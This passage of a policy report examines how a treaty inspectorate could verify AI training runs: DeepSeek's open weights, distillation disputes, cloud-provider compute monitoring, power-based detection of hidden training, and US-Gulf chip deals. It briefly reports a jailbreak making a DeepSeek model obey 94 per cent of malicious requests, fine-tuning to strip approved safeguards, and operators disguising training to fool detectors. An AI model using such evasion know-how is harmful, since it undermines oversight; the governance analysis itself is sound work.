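Checking that DeepSeek trained the model as it claimed would expose much the same information as at a closed laboratory, apart from the final weights, which are already public. The weights don't show how DeepSeek produced them, so re-running part of the training would still require the rest of the recipe. DeepSeek would also have to explain steps that left no trace in the finished model, because when V4's training became unstable, its software automatically returned to a slightly earlier point and continued with different settings.

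DeepSeek may have made this check easier. Chips normally add long lists of numbers in varying order, which produces tiny rounding differences, so two runs of the same program may not give identical weights. A Verifier then has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a cheat may hide something among them. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that always adds in the same order and produces results that match to the last bit. DeepSeek built it to find errors and keep training consistent, but an inspector could use it too. On the same type of chip, a repeated stretch of training should match the original exactly, and any difference would need an explanation.

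Publishing a model helps outsiders most in checking the model's properties. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published the results of tests it had run on several DeepSeek models using its own machines. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. A rival government had tested the models without DeepSeek's permission or a visit to its offices, but it could not have learned from such tests whether the training data contained something that an agreement forbids.

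Accounting for known data centres would be as intrusive for DeepSeek as for OpenAI or Anthropic. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 provide 17.9 million chip-hours a year, and V3 used 2.8 million of them. The remaining 15 million would be enough for two runs above the threshold. To show that no such run took place, DeepSeek would have to account for its experiments, its next models and the chips that serve its customers, and having published its last model does not help with any of these.

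The search for hidden chips may be the most dangerous check for DeepSeek because it would show where the company got its chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia could sell the H800 there only until the rules changed in October 2023. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules barred from China. The official did not make the evidence public, and the claim remains an allegation.

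If the allegation is true, an honest chip declaration would give the American government serial numbers that could help it find the sellers. American prosecutors have already charged people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. DeepSeek could lose its suppliers and its reputation, even if it had followed every rule on how it used the chips. If the allegation is false, chip accounting could clear the company, but it would still show a rival government how much computing power DeepSeek has and where it buys its chips.

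A treaty could promise not to punish past purchases. The United States would then have to give up cases against smugglers, at least those that rely on inspection evidence, and might see this as a reward for breaking its laws. Inspectors could instead count chips without recording where they came from. That would protect the sellers but weaken the search for hidden sites, because nobody could compare the count with the manufacturer's records.

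### The distillation accusations

DeepSeek's training data could expose it to another dispute. American companies accuse it of training its models on their models' outputs without permission, a form of distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of this. In February 2026 it repeated the accusation to a committee of the House of Representatives, and said that people linked to DeepSeek had used third parties to get around OpenAI's access restrictions.

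Later that month, Anthropic made the more specific claim that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese organisations of copying American models on an industrial scale. By July the subject had reached diplomacy, and *US-China AI rivalry, part 1* (Li, 2026) lists intellectual property theft and the risks of open-source models among the topics for US-China talks planned for September.

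DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in September 2025, in material published with a *Nature* paper on its R1 model. It said it had trained the underlying V3 model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added text from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that some of the web pages contained answers written by those models. This reply came before Anthropic's accusation and does not address it. The Chinese government has rejected the American allegations as groundless.

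Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic holds the account records and DeepSeek holds the training data. The published weights do not help much. V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, which could result from deliberate distillation or from training on many web pages containing ChatGPT's answers.

The compute calculation would not help either. If each of the 150,000 exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens, less than one part in 100,000 of V4-Pro's training data. They would change the number of operations too little to notice, and inspectors who repeated random stretches of the run would probably miss them. Inspectors would have to search the data itself, especially data from the later stages of training, where a few good examples can have a large effect.

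They would also have to establish whose outputs they had found. Distillation is a standard technique, and DeepSeek used it openly to combine V4's specialist models, so a log showing that one model learned from another does not prove wrongdoing.

A trusted cluster, if one is built, could compare DeepSeek's data with Anthropic's records of the suspicious accounts and report only how much text they share. Both companies would still have to hand over sensitive files. The test rule does not forbid distillation, so inspectors would have no mandate to look for it, but DeepSeek would still have reason to worry that they might come across it. The company would want to know what inspectors may do with evidence of something the agreement does not cover before it let anyone search its data or count its chips.

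### Why a check after release comes too late

The test rule does not specify when inspections happen. The timing matters less for a closed developer, because it can withdraw a model that fails a check. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

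DeepSeek could not do this with V4. It could close its service and remove the download page, but people who already had the weights would keep them and could share them. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right points, since developers lose control once they publish.

Other people can also change the weights. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of all the parameters of the DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Developers do this for ordinary reasons, such as making a model better at a particular task, but someone could also do it to remove safeguards that an inspector has approved. A pass certificate would apply only to the version that DeepSeek published, and no inspectorate could keep up with every altered copy.

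Any check meant to prevent harm therefore has to happen between the end of training and the release. The weights are still secret then, so DeepSeek has the same kind of exposure as a closed laboratory, but much less to lose. If the weights leaked a month early, DeepSeek would lose a month's head start on a model it was about to give away, while a closed laboratory would lose exclusive control of a model it had meant to sell for as long as customers wanted it.

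A delay could harm DeepSeek more than a leak would. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that the model's reasoning trails the best closed models by about three to six months. A six-week inspection would lengthen a three-month lag by half. The same delay would also hurt a closed developer, but it might keep earning money from its previous model in the meantime. Other companies already have free copies of DeepSeek's previous model, which bring DeepSeek no income.

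### Whether public scrutiny can replace inspectors

Supporters of open weights can argue the reverse. An inspectorate might have a few dozen specialists and a fixed list of tests. Once DeepSeek publishes a model, thousands of researchers can examine it for as long as they like, without asking for access or submitting findings for approval. Nobody who downloads V4 has to accept terms like those OpenAI set for METR's team.

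This freedom has led to findings that a treaty inspector would probably never have looked for. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with serious security flaws when the request mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so it could separate the model's behaviour from the effects of any filters in DeepSeek's service. Outsiders often cannot do this with a closed model.

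Publication also makes it hard for a developer to show inspectors one model and release another. Anyone can compare a hash of the published file with the hash of the model the inspectors tested. Customers of a closed model have to trust that the company is serving them the version that passed.

These advantages are real, but they cover only one of the four checks, the one on the model's properties, and mostly only after release. Public testers can warn people about a dangerous ability but cannot take it away from those who want it. They also cannot see the data, count the chips or find any second model that DeepSeek trained but never published. An agreement that excused open-weight developers from inspection because their work is public would let a developer publish one harmless model and keep a forbidden one to itself. A more sensible concession would drop the inspectors' tests of properties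 that anyone can measure, keep a short check before release, and leave chip accounting as strict as it is for everyone else.

### Apertus and OLMo

Two projects have published much more than DeepSeek. EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, released Apertus in September 2025 together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released OLMo 3 in November 2025. Both projects publish their training code and copies of the weights from different stages of training. Ai2 also publishes its training data, while the Apertus team provides the means to rebuild its own. Ai2 offers a tool that searches the training data for passages that match the model's output.

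| | DeepSeek-V4 | Apertus | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Published | Published | Published |
| Training data | Described by category | Others can rebuild it | Published |
| Training code | Parts published | Published | Published |
| Copies from during training | Not published | Published | Published |
| FLOP for the largest model (rough formula) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

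Checking how these projects made their models would reveal almost nothing new and would not need their cooperation. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Repeating a thousandth of that run would take about 4,400 chip-hours on the kind of chip assumed earlier, or less than $9,000 at $2 an hour, which a university could afford. If the result matched the published weights, it would be strong evidence that the record of that part of the training is accurate. DeepSeek's public documents do not allow anyone to obtain such evidence.

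Such openness has drawbacks for developers. The Apertus team left out websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to collect their content, and also applied these requests to older copies of the sites. A commercial developer may not want to give up that material, or to tell copyright holders what it used. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. With settlements of that size possible, DeepSeek's vague description of its data looks prudent, whatever the data contains.

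Apertus and OLMo are also smaller than the leading models and do not compete with them. Both fall below 10^25 FLOP, so the test rule would not require their makers to declare them. If either project grew past the threshold, its exposure would be mostly compliance costs. Paying for staff and idle machines could still be a burden, since a public institute or nonprofit has no large income from selling access to its model.

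Apertus shows that state-backed developers can be open about their models. Swiss public institutions funded and built it, trained it on a public supercomputer, and disclosed far more than DeepSeek, a private company, though this comparison doesn't settle how much influence the Chinese government has over such companies. The Swiss team published so much because it wanted others to be able to inspect the model and build on it. A defence ministry that paid for a model would usually want to keep those details secret.

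Even so, inspectors could not learn everything from the project's public files. Apertus was one of many jobs on Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano that other scientists and the Swiss weather service also use. To account for the machine's hours, inspectors would have to ask what those users were running, and the users have not agreed to publish their work.

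## Cloud companies whose machines hold other people's secrets

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google run other people's work on a far larger scale than the supercomputer in Lugano. They rent chips to individuals, companies and government agencies, and a few of these customers train large AI models. Under the test rule, such a customer would declare its own training run, but the cloud company would have to account for the hours its chips ran. It could therefore face inspection over a model it did not make and cannot see.

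### Why inspectors go to the owner of the chips

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that governments should regulate advanced AI partly through the companies that supply its computing power. One provider often serves several AI developers, so a regulator can reach all of them through a single company. The provider also knows which customers rent enough chips to warrant oversight and can leave the rest alone. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding as the law requires.

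Inspectors also have a practical reason to start with the provider. The customer may be a few dozen people in another country, while the provider controls the building that houses the chips, cables and electricity meters. Owners are also easier to find than chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular sites, though it looked only for large sites. To locate the others, an inspector would probably start with the owners' records.

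This approach works less well when the provider and the developer are the same company, as when Google trains Gemini in its own data centres, because a provider has little reason to report itself. For these cases, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspection by the regulator.

### Four jobs for a cloud company

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing.

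Cloud providers already help protect customers' models and data from theft by guarding the buildings, hardware and networks, while customers look after their own software and staff. Heim and colleagues think this stops most opportunistic attackers but not a well-resourced group working for a state. An inspection regime would add monitoring equipment that also needs protection from attack.

Record keeping means storing who rented which chips and when. Providers already do most of this to bill customers. The records would be especially useful after an incident, when a government wants to know who trained a particular model, and the provider could keep them private until then.

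Verifying takes more effort because the provider has to compare a customer's claims with what the machines did. A customer might say it used its chips for several small models instead of one large one. The provider would then ask how the customer had divided the chip hours among those models and compare the answer with its own readings.

Enforcement means refusing computing power to a customer who breaks the rules. This is technically easy, since providers can already close accounts, but a customer disconnected by mistake could lose its service or an expensive training run. Mistaken suspicion does less harm, because the customer may only have to answer some questions.

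Heim and colleagues designed these roles mainly for a government that regulates companies on its own territory. In an agreement between rivals, a cloud company that checks its customers would still be on the Prover's side. China would not accept Microsoft's word about what happens in Microsoft's data centres, so foreign inspectors would need evidence of their own.

### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

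| Information | What it can show | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Who pays, which chips they rent and for how long, and so the most computing they could have done | What the chips did, and sometimes who is really behind the account |
| Chip count and connections | Whether a customer has enough closely linked chips for a large training run | Whether the customer used them for one |
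| Network traffic | Which machines work together, and how much data enters or leaves | The meaning of encrypted data |
| Power use | When the chips are busy, and often what type of work they are doing | The model, its training data and its purpose |

The table mostly follows Heim and colleagues' account. Cloud companies already collect the first three kinds of information, and many also record power use. None of it shows what data a customer used, how it designed its model or whether it ran a required safety test. To learn that, the provider would have to read the customer's code and data, unless Confidential Computing improves enough to establish these facts without disclosing anything else. The information therefore helps mainly with one of the four checks, accounting for the hours of known data centres.

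Even readings taken outside the machines can reveal secrets. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) notes that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of neural networks. A slow meter on a whole building probably exposes much less than a fast probe on a single chip, so the inspectors' choice of sensor matters to customers.

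### Telling a training run from a popular model

Suppose two customers each rent 20,000 chips of the kind described earlier for 30 days. Each has 14.4 million chip-hours, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twice the threshold. One trains a new model, while the other uses a finished model to answer questions from the public. Their bills are identical, so someone reading them can tell only that either customer could have trained a model above the threshold.

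Training a model and serving it to the public use the machines differently, however. In training, all 20,000 chips work on one job. They calculate and exchange results, typically about once a second, and little data enters or leaves the building. When a finished model answers the public, smaller groups of chips handle separate requests, which arrive from the internet at an uneven rate. If the provider sees a constant load, heavy traffic between the machines and little traffic to the outside, it has good reason to suspect training.

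A customer can also train a model and then serve it to users. If the first customer trains for 15 days and then opens its model to the public, training takes 7.2 million chip-hours, slightly more than the 7 million needed to reach the threshold. If the provider thinks training ended two days earlier than it did, it counts only 6.2 million hours and wrongly concludes that the rule does not apply. The provider therefore has to estimate how much of each kind of work the chips did, as well as tell the two kinds apart.

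Experiments on recognising training have so far gone well under favourable conditions. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm of training in a whole site's power supply. When the operator did not try to hide it, their method detected training at least 96 per cent of the time from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. But the readings were simulated, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm.

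Gargiulo and Kulp used real hardware, but only one chip. They clamped a probe around its power cables and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished between training, use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. An operator can lower such detection rates by disguising training, although the most effective disguises in both studies made training slower or more expensive.

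Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used more than 1,400 labelled records to build a classifier that recognises training from counters already on the chips, without a probe. A cloud company could use these counters to monitor its customers with almost no overhead, but a foreign inspector could not rely on them. The operator controls the software that reads the counters and could make it report false values.

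Even an accurate detector will flag some innocent customers. Suppose customers declare 1,000 large jobs as ordinary use, but 20 of them are really training. A detector with a 96 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 19 of the 20 training jobs and about 10 of the 980 honest ones, so about one in three flagged jobs would be honest. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it would flag about 49 honest jobs, far more than the 19 training jobs. Heim and colleagues think 5 per cent may be too high for real use and want providers to investigate doubtful cases further.

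*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and use may become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge. Some training already includes long periods in which a model writes answers and then learns from the best of them, and those periods can look like ordinary use.

### The company's own secrets

Checks on how a customer made its model and what the model can do could mainly expose the customer's secrets, while the two checks on data centres could expose the cloud company's own.

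Some hyperscalers, including Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips. A Verifier needs to know a chip's actual speed to convert chip-hours into FLOP. It can buy and measure a chip that is on general sale, but for one that the company keeps in its own buildings, it would need the company's figures or a sample. Inspectors who trace cables to see which machines can work together would also learn the layout of the data centre, including how the company links and cools thousands of chips.

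Utilisation, the share of capacity that customers use, is commercially sensitive because it affects prices. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 chips would earn about $1.75 billion a year if all were rented all year. If an inspection showed that customers were renting 60 per cent of that capacity instead of the 90 per cent everyone assumed, the idle share would be worth about $700 million a year, not $175 million. A large customer who knew this could demand a lower price.

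Inspectors searching for hidden sites would ask about chip orders and new buildings, which would expose the cloud company's expansion plans. Customer names are also sensitive, because a rival could try to win those customers over, and anyone who learned how many chips a particular developer had reserved could infer something about its next model.

Outsiders already know some of this. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 leading chips need. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research on how jobs run on their machines. But Heim and colleagues point out that in 2024 no major provider published exactly how it allocated, measured and billed computing. These secrets are probably worth less to a thief than a leading model's weights, because a competitor who learned the layout of a data centre would still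 have to build one.

### What the company owes its customers

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, describes what the three largest American cloud providers promise. Amazon says it will not use customers' content without their consent and will disclose it only when the law or a binding order requires it to. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it gives no government its encryption keys or a backdoor. Google's terms are less explicit, since they let it process customers' data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. All three also offer encryption and Confidential Computing, which can prevent the provider from reading the data.

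A cloud company may therefore be unable to give inspectors what they want. For partial re-execution, the customer would have to supply the code and unlock the data. New contracts could require customers to cooperate, but the company would have to renegotiate existing ones or wait for them to expire.

Privacy law also gives cloud companies duties towards people who are not their customers. The European Union's data protection law mainly protects individuals, so it places few limits on reporting that a company rented 20,000 chips. It places more limits on sharing training data, which can contain names, medical details or private messages. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, a close ally, because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Sending such data to an inspectorate that included China would probably meet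 even more resistance.

Government customers may be the hardest to accommodate. Some cloud companies store classified data, and US arms-export rules require companies to keep weapons-related data away from foreign persons. A foreign inspector could not freely enter a hall that held such data. The provider could move government work into separate buildings, but inspectors would then need another way to account for the chips there.

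If an inspection leaked a customer's secrets, the customer would suffer most of the loss. The cloud company would lose money only if customers sued it or took their business elsewhere. The formula for exposure counts only what the developer could lose, so it understates the harm that inspecting a cloud company could cause.

### The Fourth Amendment problem

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, but it does not restrict a private company that searches for its own reasons. Much of Lu's analysis concerns when a cloud company that monitors its customers under a reporting law becomes an agent of the government.

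American courts have dealt with a similar question about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report any such images they discover, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files, because no law required the scanning. Lu reasons that a duty to report training runs a provider already knows about would probably not make it an agent either. A duty to search customers' data for dangerous models would be harder to defend, because the big providers are not known to do this now and could hardly claim a business reason for it.

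Whether customers can expect privacy also depends on the type of information. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court held that callers cannot expect privacy for the numbers they dial, because the telephone company records them for its own business. Lu thinks the same reasoning covers usage logs and the amount of computing a customer buys, but argues that customers can reasonably expect encrypted training data to remain private. The courts have not settled this, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy. Courts also disagree about whether customers consent to searches by accepting a provider's terms of service.

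If software flags a customer and officials then open the customer's files, the officials may learn more than the provider knew. Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to look at files that software flagged but no employee checked.

Lu sees a further problem under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. A requirement to report facts such as chip-hours would probably be lawful. A requirement to judge whether a model could serve malicious purposes is more doubtful because it asks for an opinion. Lu also argues that the government could not force providers to write software that breaks their own encryption. Other commentators disagree. In 2016 the FBI demanded such software from Apple but then got into the phone another way, and the courts did not decide the question.

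If Lu is right, a cloud company could lawfully report how long its chips ran and for whom, but inspectors who want training data should get it from the customer. Hours and chip counts only weakly indicate how dangerous a model is, so they may be the least useful information to collect even though they are the safest.

### American reporting rules since 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 called for owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. In a month, a cluster a tenth of that size can reach the test rule's threshold of 10^25 operations. The order also called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations.

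On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft rule on the cloud reports. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, telephone numbers and internet addresses. The draft also required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those who had nothing to do with AI. Critics objected that this would harm privacy and make American cloud services less competitive.

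President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. This removed the legal basis for the draft rule's reports on AI training, but not necessarily for its identity checks, because the rule also rested on an order from his first term about foreign hackers who use American cloud services. Lu still described the Commerce Department's text as a draft in autumn 2025, and draft rules are not binding. As of December 2026, no cloud company owes the government a report under the 2023 order, and any duty to report customers' training runs would need a different legal basis.

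### Who pays for the monitoring equipment

A Verifier would not trust a sensor that the cloud company had bought and installed. The inspectorate would therefore probably supply and guard the equipment, while the company paid for escorts, rewiring and lost time. The company could recover some of that money by raising prices, so customers who never train a model might pay too.

Power meters are likely to be the cheapest option. The method Kimpson and colleagues propose needs only two readings a second, and an inspector could clamp the meter around a cable supplying the site. The probe Gargiulo and Kulp tested monitors one chip, so a site with 20,000 chips would need 20,000 probes unless inspectors checked only a sample. Gargiulo and Kulp also expect that someone would probably have to monitor the equipment on site all the time. Network taps, which record data passing between machines, would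 have to go on many separate cables. Sealed enclosures, which show whether anybody has opened them, would complicate repairs because both sides might have to be present for each repair.

The optimistic estimate of tens of millions of dollars that the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected was for developing such hardware, not for installing it. A rough calculation for an imaginary site with 20,000 chips suggests which of the other costs matter:

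| Cause | Chip-hours lost | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down every chip for one day to install equipment | 480,000 | $960,000 |
| Repeating 6 per cent of one training run at the threshold | 420,000 | $840,000 |
| Equipment that slows every chip by 1 per cent for a year | 1.75 million | $3.5 million |

On these assumptions, a slight permanent slowdown costs more in a year than installation. Cloud companies therefore have good reason to prefer passive meters, which do not slow the chips, to devices that handle the traffic itself.

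A lower threshold would also raise costs because more sites would need monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a strict regime with continuous access for inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and, as a last resort, complete shutdown of a site. They consider only whether this is technically feasible and set aside legal and commercial obstacles. Those obstacles would be severe at a cloud company, since a shutdown would also cut off customers who had broken no rules.

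### Whether hyperscalers lose or gain

Hyperscalers would probably face the largest total burden. They have more chips, buildings and customers than other providers, and inspectors would have to account for every large job. A small provider that rents its whole cluster to one developer would have much simpler records.

However, small providers may suffer more in proportion to their size. Suppose every provider needs a compliance team that costs $5 million a year. A company with a million chips pays $5 per chip, while one with 5,000 chips pays $1,000 per chip, or about 6 per cent of what each chip could earn in a year at $2 an hour. Heim and colleagues expect only limited effects on competition if the rules cover just the largest workloads, but they warn that regulation could keep smaller companies out of the market and give hyperscalers more power.

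Hyperscalers might profit from inspection. If a training run needed a certificate, and only a few data centres had the equipment to issue one, developers would have to rent space there. Hyperscalers that owned those data centres could charge more, and any that trained their own models would learn how much computing their competitors use. A hyperscaler might then have to decide whether to report a competitor, and would benefit if that competitor's work stopped.

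This advantage depends on who issues the certificates. If an independent inspectorate approved any site that met a public standard and lent the equipment to small providers, hyperscalers would have little control over who could train models. They would gain much more if governments let them certify their own customers. No such system exists yet, so nobody can measure the effect.

Inspection could also drive developers who distrust it to providers in countries without such rules. The inspected companies would lose business, and the world's training runs would be no easier to check. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could respond by selling advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar oversight. Cloud companies in those countries would then have to accept foreign conditions to get the chips, as some developers in the Gulf have already done.

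## Gulf developers that accepted American conditions for chips

G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Riyadh have accepted monitoring by the US government, not because a treaty required it but as a condition of buying the most advanced American chips. These deals are the closest existing equivalent to foreign inspection of AI developers, but they are meant to keep American technology away from China, not to limit what anyone trains.

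G42 and Humain both answer to their governments. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own minority stakes in G42. Humain belongs to two arms of the Saudi state. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, keeps 51 per cent and the oil company Aramco has acquired 49 per cent, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *PIF and Aramco Complete HUMAIN Deal to Expand Saudi Arabia's AI Capabilities*.

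Each developer has published some weights. G42's subsidiary Inception and its partners released the weights of Jais, a family of Arabic and English models. Humain released those of a small version of its Arabic model, ALLAM, but offers a larger version through its own chat service. G42 also joined an alliance for open models that Nvidia started (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). The largest Jais models released by the end of 2025 have 70 billion parameters. A model of that size would need about 24 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^25 FLOP, far more than Jais was trained on.

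The test rule would therefore not cover these models, but it could easily cover the next ones. In November 2025 the United States allowed each company to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips. Even if these chips were only as fast as the older ones in the earlier calculations, 35,000 of them would reach the threshold in about eight days.

### Who runs the machines

*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares four Gulf deals using public sources. It predates the export licences, so the last column describes what was known in October 2025.

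| Deal | Who runs the computing | Who owns the site | Security arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 | Microsoft | G42 | Binding agreement between the companies, text unpublished |
| Stargate UAE, a planned campus in Abu Dhabi | American firms, including OpenAI and Oracle, expected to run the AI systems | G42 | General partnership between the two governments |
| Amazon and Humain | Amazon runs the cloud, Humain its own models | Undisclosed | None disclosed |
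| Nvidia and Humain | Humain | Humain | None disclosed |

An American company that runs the cloud can see who uses it and refuse customers. If Humain runs its own machines, the United States depends on Humain's reports or on inspections. Chavez therefore thinks that, of the deals, Nvidia's gives the host country the most independence and carries the highest risk that the country will use the chips in ways the United States does not want.

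The Microsoft agreement dates from 2024, when American officials worried about G42's past links with Chinese companies such as Huawei. A joint committee is meant to meet every quarter to review compliance. But the agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centres, so G42 could run projects on other machines without being bound by it.

### Licences in 2025, and an exemption in 2026

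The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced the two approvals for 35,000 chips. It made them conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised continuous monitoring by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that administers export controls. It did not explain the requirements. Two months later, Soliman (2026) urged the department in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* to publish them so that chipmakers and data centre operators would know what to build.

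In July 2026 the United States went much further for the Emirates. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets G42 and its cloud division, Core42, receive advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. To keep this status afterwards, they must become "U.S. companies", a term the rule does not define, or obtain new approval. Export control experts quoted in *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) said they had never seen such a clause and did not know whether registering in an American state would be enough.

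The rule contains no inspection or reporting terms specific to G42. The 2025 requirements were licence conditions, so it is unclear whether they apply to chips that G42 has bought without a licence. The stated reasons for the exemption include Emirati export controls, investment in the United States and help in the war against Iran. G42 may therefore have gained freer access partly because its government was a useful ally, and not because anyone had verified more of its work.

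Saudi Arabia did not receive the same treatment as the Emirates. June Park, a political economist interviewed in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), says Washington can revoke Humain's licence for a particular product or user. She suggests that the Emirates' closer defence ties and more visible compliance system help explain the difference.

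Humain is nevertheless using American hardware. The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reports that a system using AMD's chips was running by the end of August. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* describes a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips that already has government and business users. In October Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

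### Users, reports and penalties

Microsoft says its agreement requires G42, among other restrictions on users, to check customers' identities and exclude Chinese entities. Separately, G42 chose to screen its business partners against an American sanctions and export control list, remove Huawei equipment and sell its stakes in various Chinese technology companies.

Under the July rule, Emirati government agencies may receive chips without a licence, but state-owned corporations may not. However, a company can use advanced AI without importing chips, so a list of approved chip buyers does not show who benefits from the computing. For example, Adnoc, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, agreed in November to use OpenAI's models on machines in the Emirates, according to The National's *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (2026).

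Most of what is known about reporting comes from G42. It says its chips will operate in a Regulated Technology Environment, a secured computing system it developed with guidance from both governments. G42 has also announced a framework to verify where the chips are and who physically controls them, and to provide "continuous transparency into deployment and authorized end-use". MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Announces Assurance Framework To Secure Advanced US AI Chips* adds that cryptographic tools would track how heavily the chips are used, and even individual tokens. If American officials received such detailed figures, they could learn a good deal about G42's customers.

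How much of this works is uncertain. According to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department said in spring 2026 that the secured environment was "already operational" but that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" a common operating picture, a shared view of the same monitoring information. Yet when G42 announced its 2025 licence, it said that the licensing built on such a picture (AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*). The two statements may have referred to different systems. Outsiders cannot tell what American officials see, or how often.

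Inspection rights are even less certain. Chavez expected the licences for both countries to require logs, audits and access for American inspectors, but neither government has published terms that confirm this. BIS keeps an export control officer in the Emirates who works with local authorities against smuggling. The July rule does not give that officer the right to enter G42's data centres or examine its models.

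A breach of the Microsoft agreement can reportedly lead to financial penalties and arbitration in London. The American government can also revoke a licence or let G42's exemption lapse. That would stop further deliveries, but the installed chips would still work. Chavez warns that revocation is costly and comes only after the damage is done, and prefers oversight that detects problems early.

### How much of the test rule these terms cover

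The known terms would not establish that G42 or Humain made a model as claimed. Neither company is known to have promised the United States the files needed for partial re-execution. A record that an authorised team used 10,000 chips in March, for example, does not show what the team trained.

The terms also do not let American officials test whether a Gulf model has the required properties. American export law still forbids certain uses of the chips, but enforcing those restrictions is different from examining a model. Anyone can run the tests on the versions of Jais and ALLAM that are already public, without an agreement.

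The American conditions most closely match accounting for known data centres. Location checks can show that the chips have not left the building, and usage records can show who used them. The test rule would also require identifying every large job. In 90 days, 35,000 chips provide 75.6 million chip-hours, which at the older chips' speed is enough for ten training runs above the threshold. Approved users could carry out all ten without moving any chips.

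American officials can learn from manufacturers how many chips each buyer received, which gives them a good start on finding hidden sites. But sales records can only help them find missing American chips, so they could still miss a data centre full of Chinese ones. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and a treaty inspector would have to count its chips too.

Even an honest operator can expand a site beyond what officials have checked. Chavez imagines a site with 100,000 licensed chips that adds a few thousand more, then extra cooling and another building. Each step looks minor, so nobody reviews the whole site again, even though it is now much more powerful than the one officials approved. Automatically requiring a new inspection when total capacity passes a set limit would help.

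### The price of the chips

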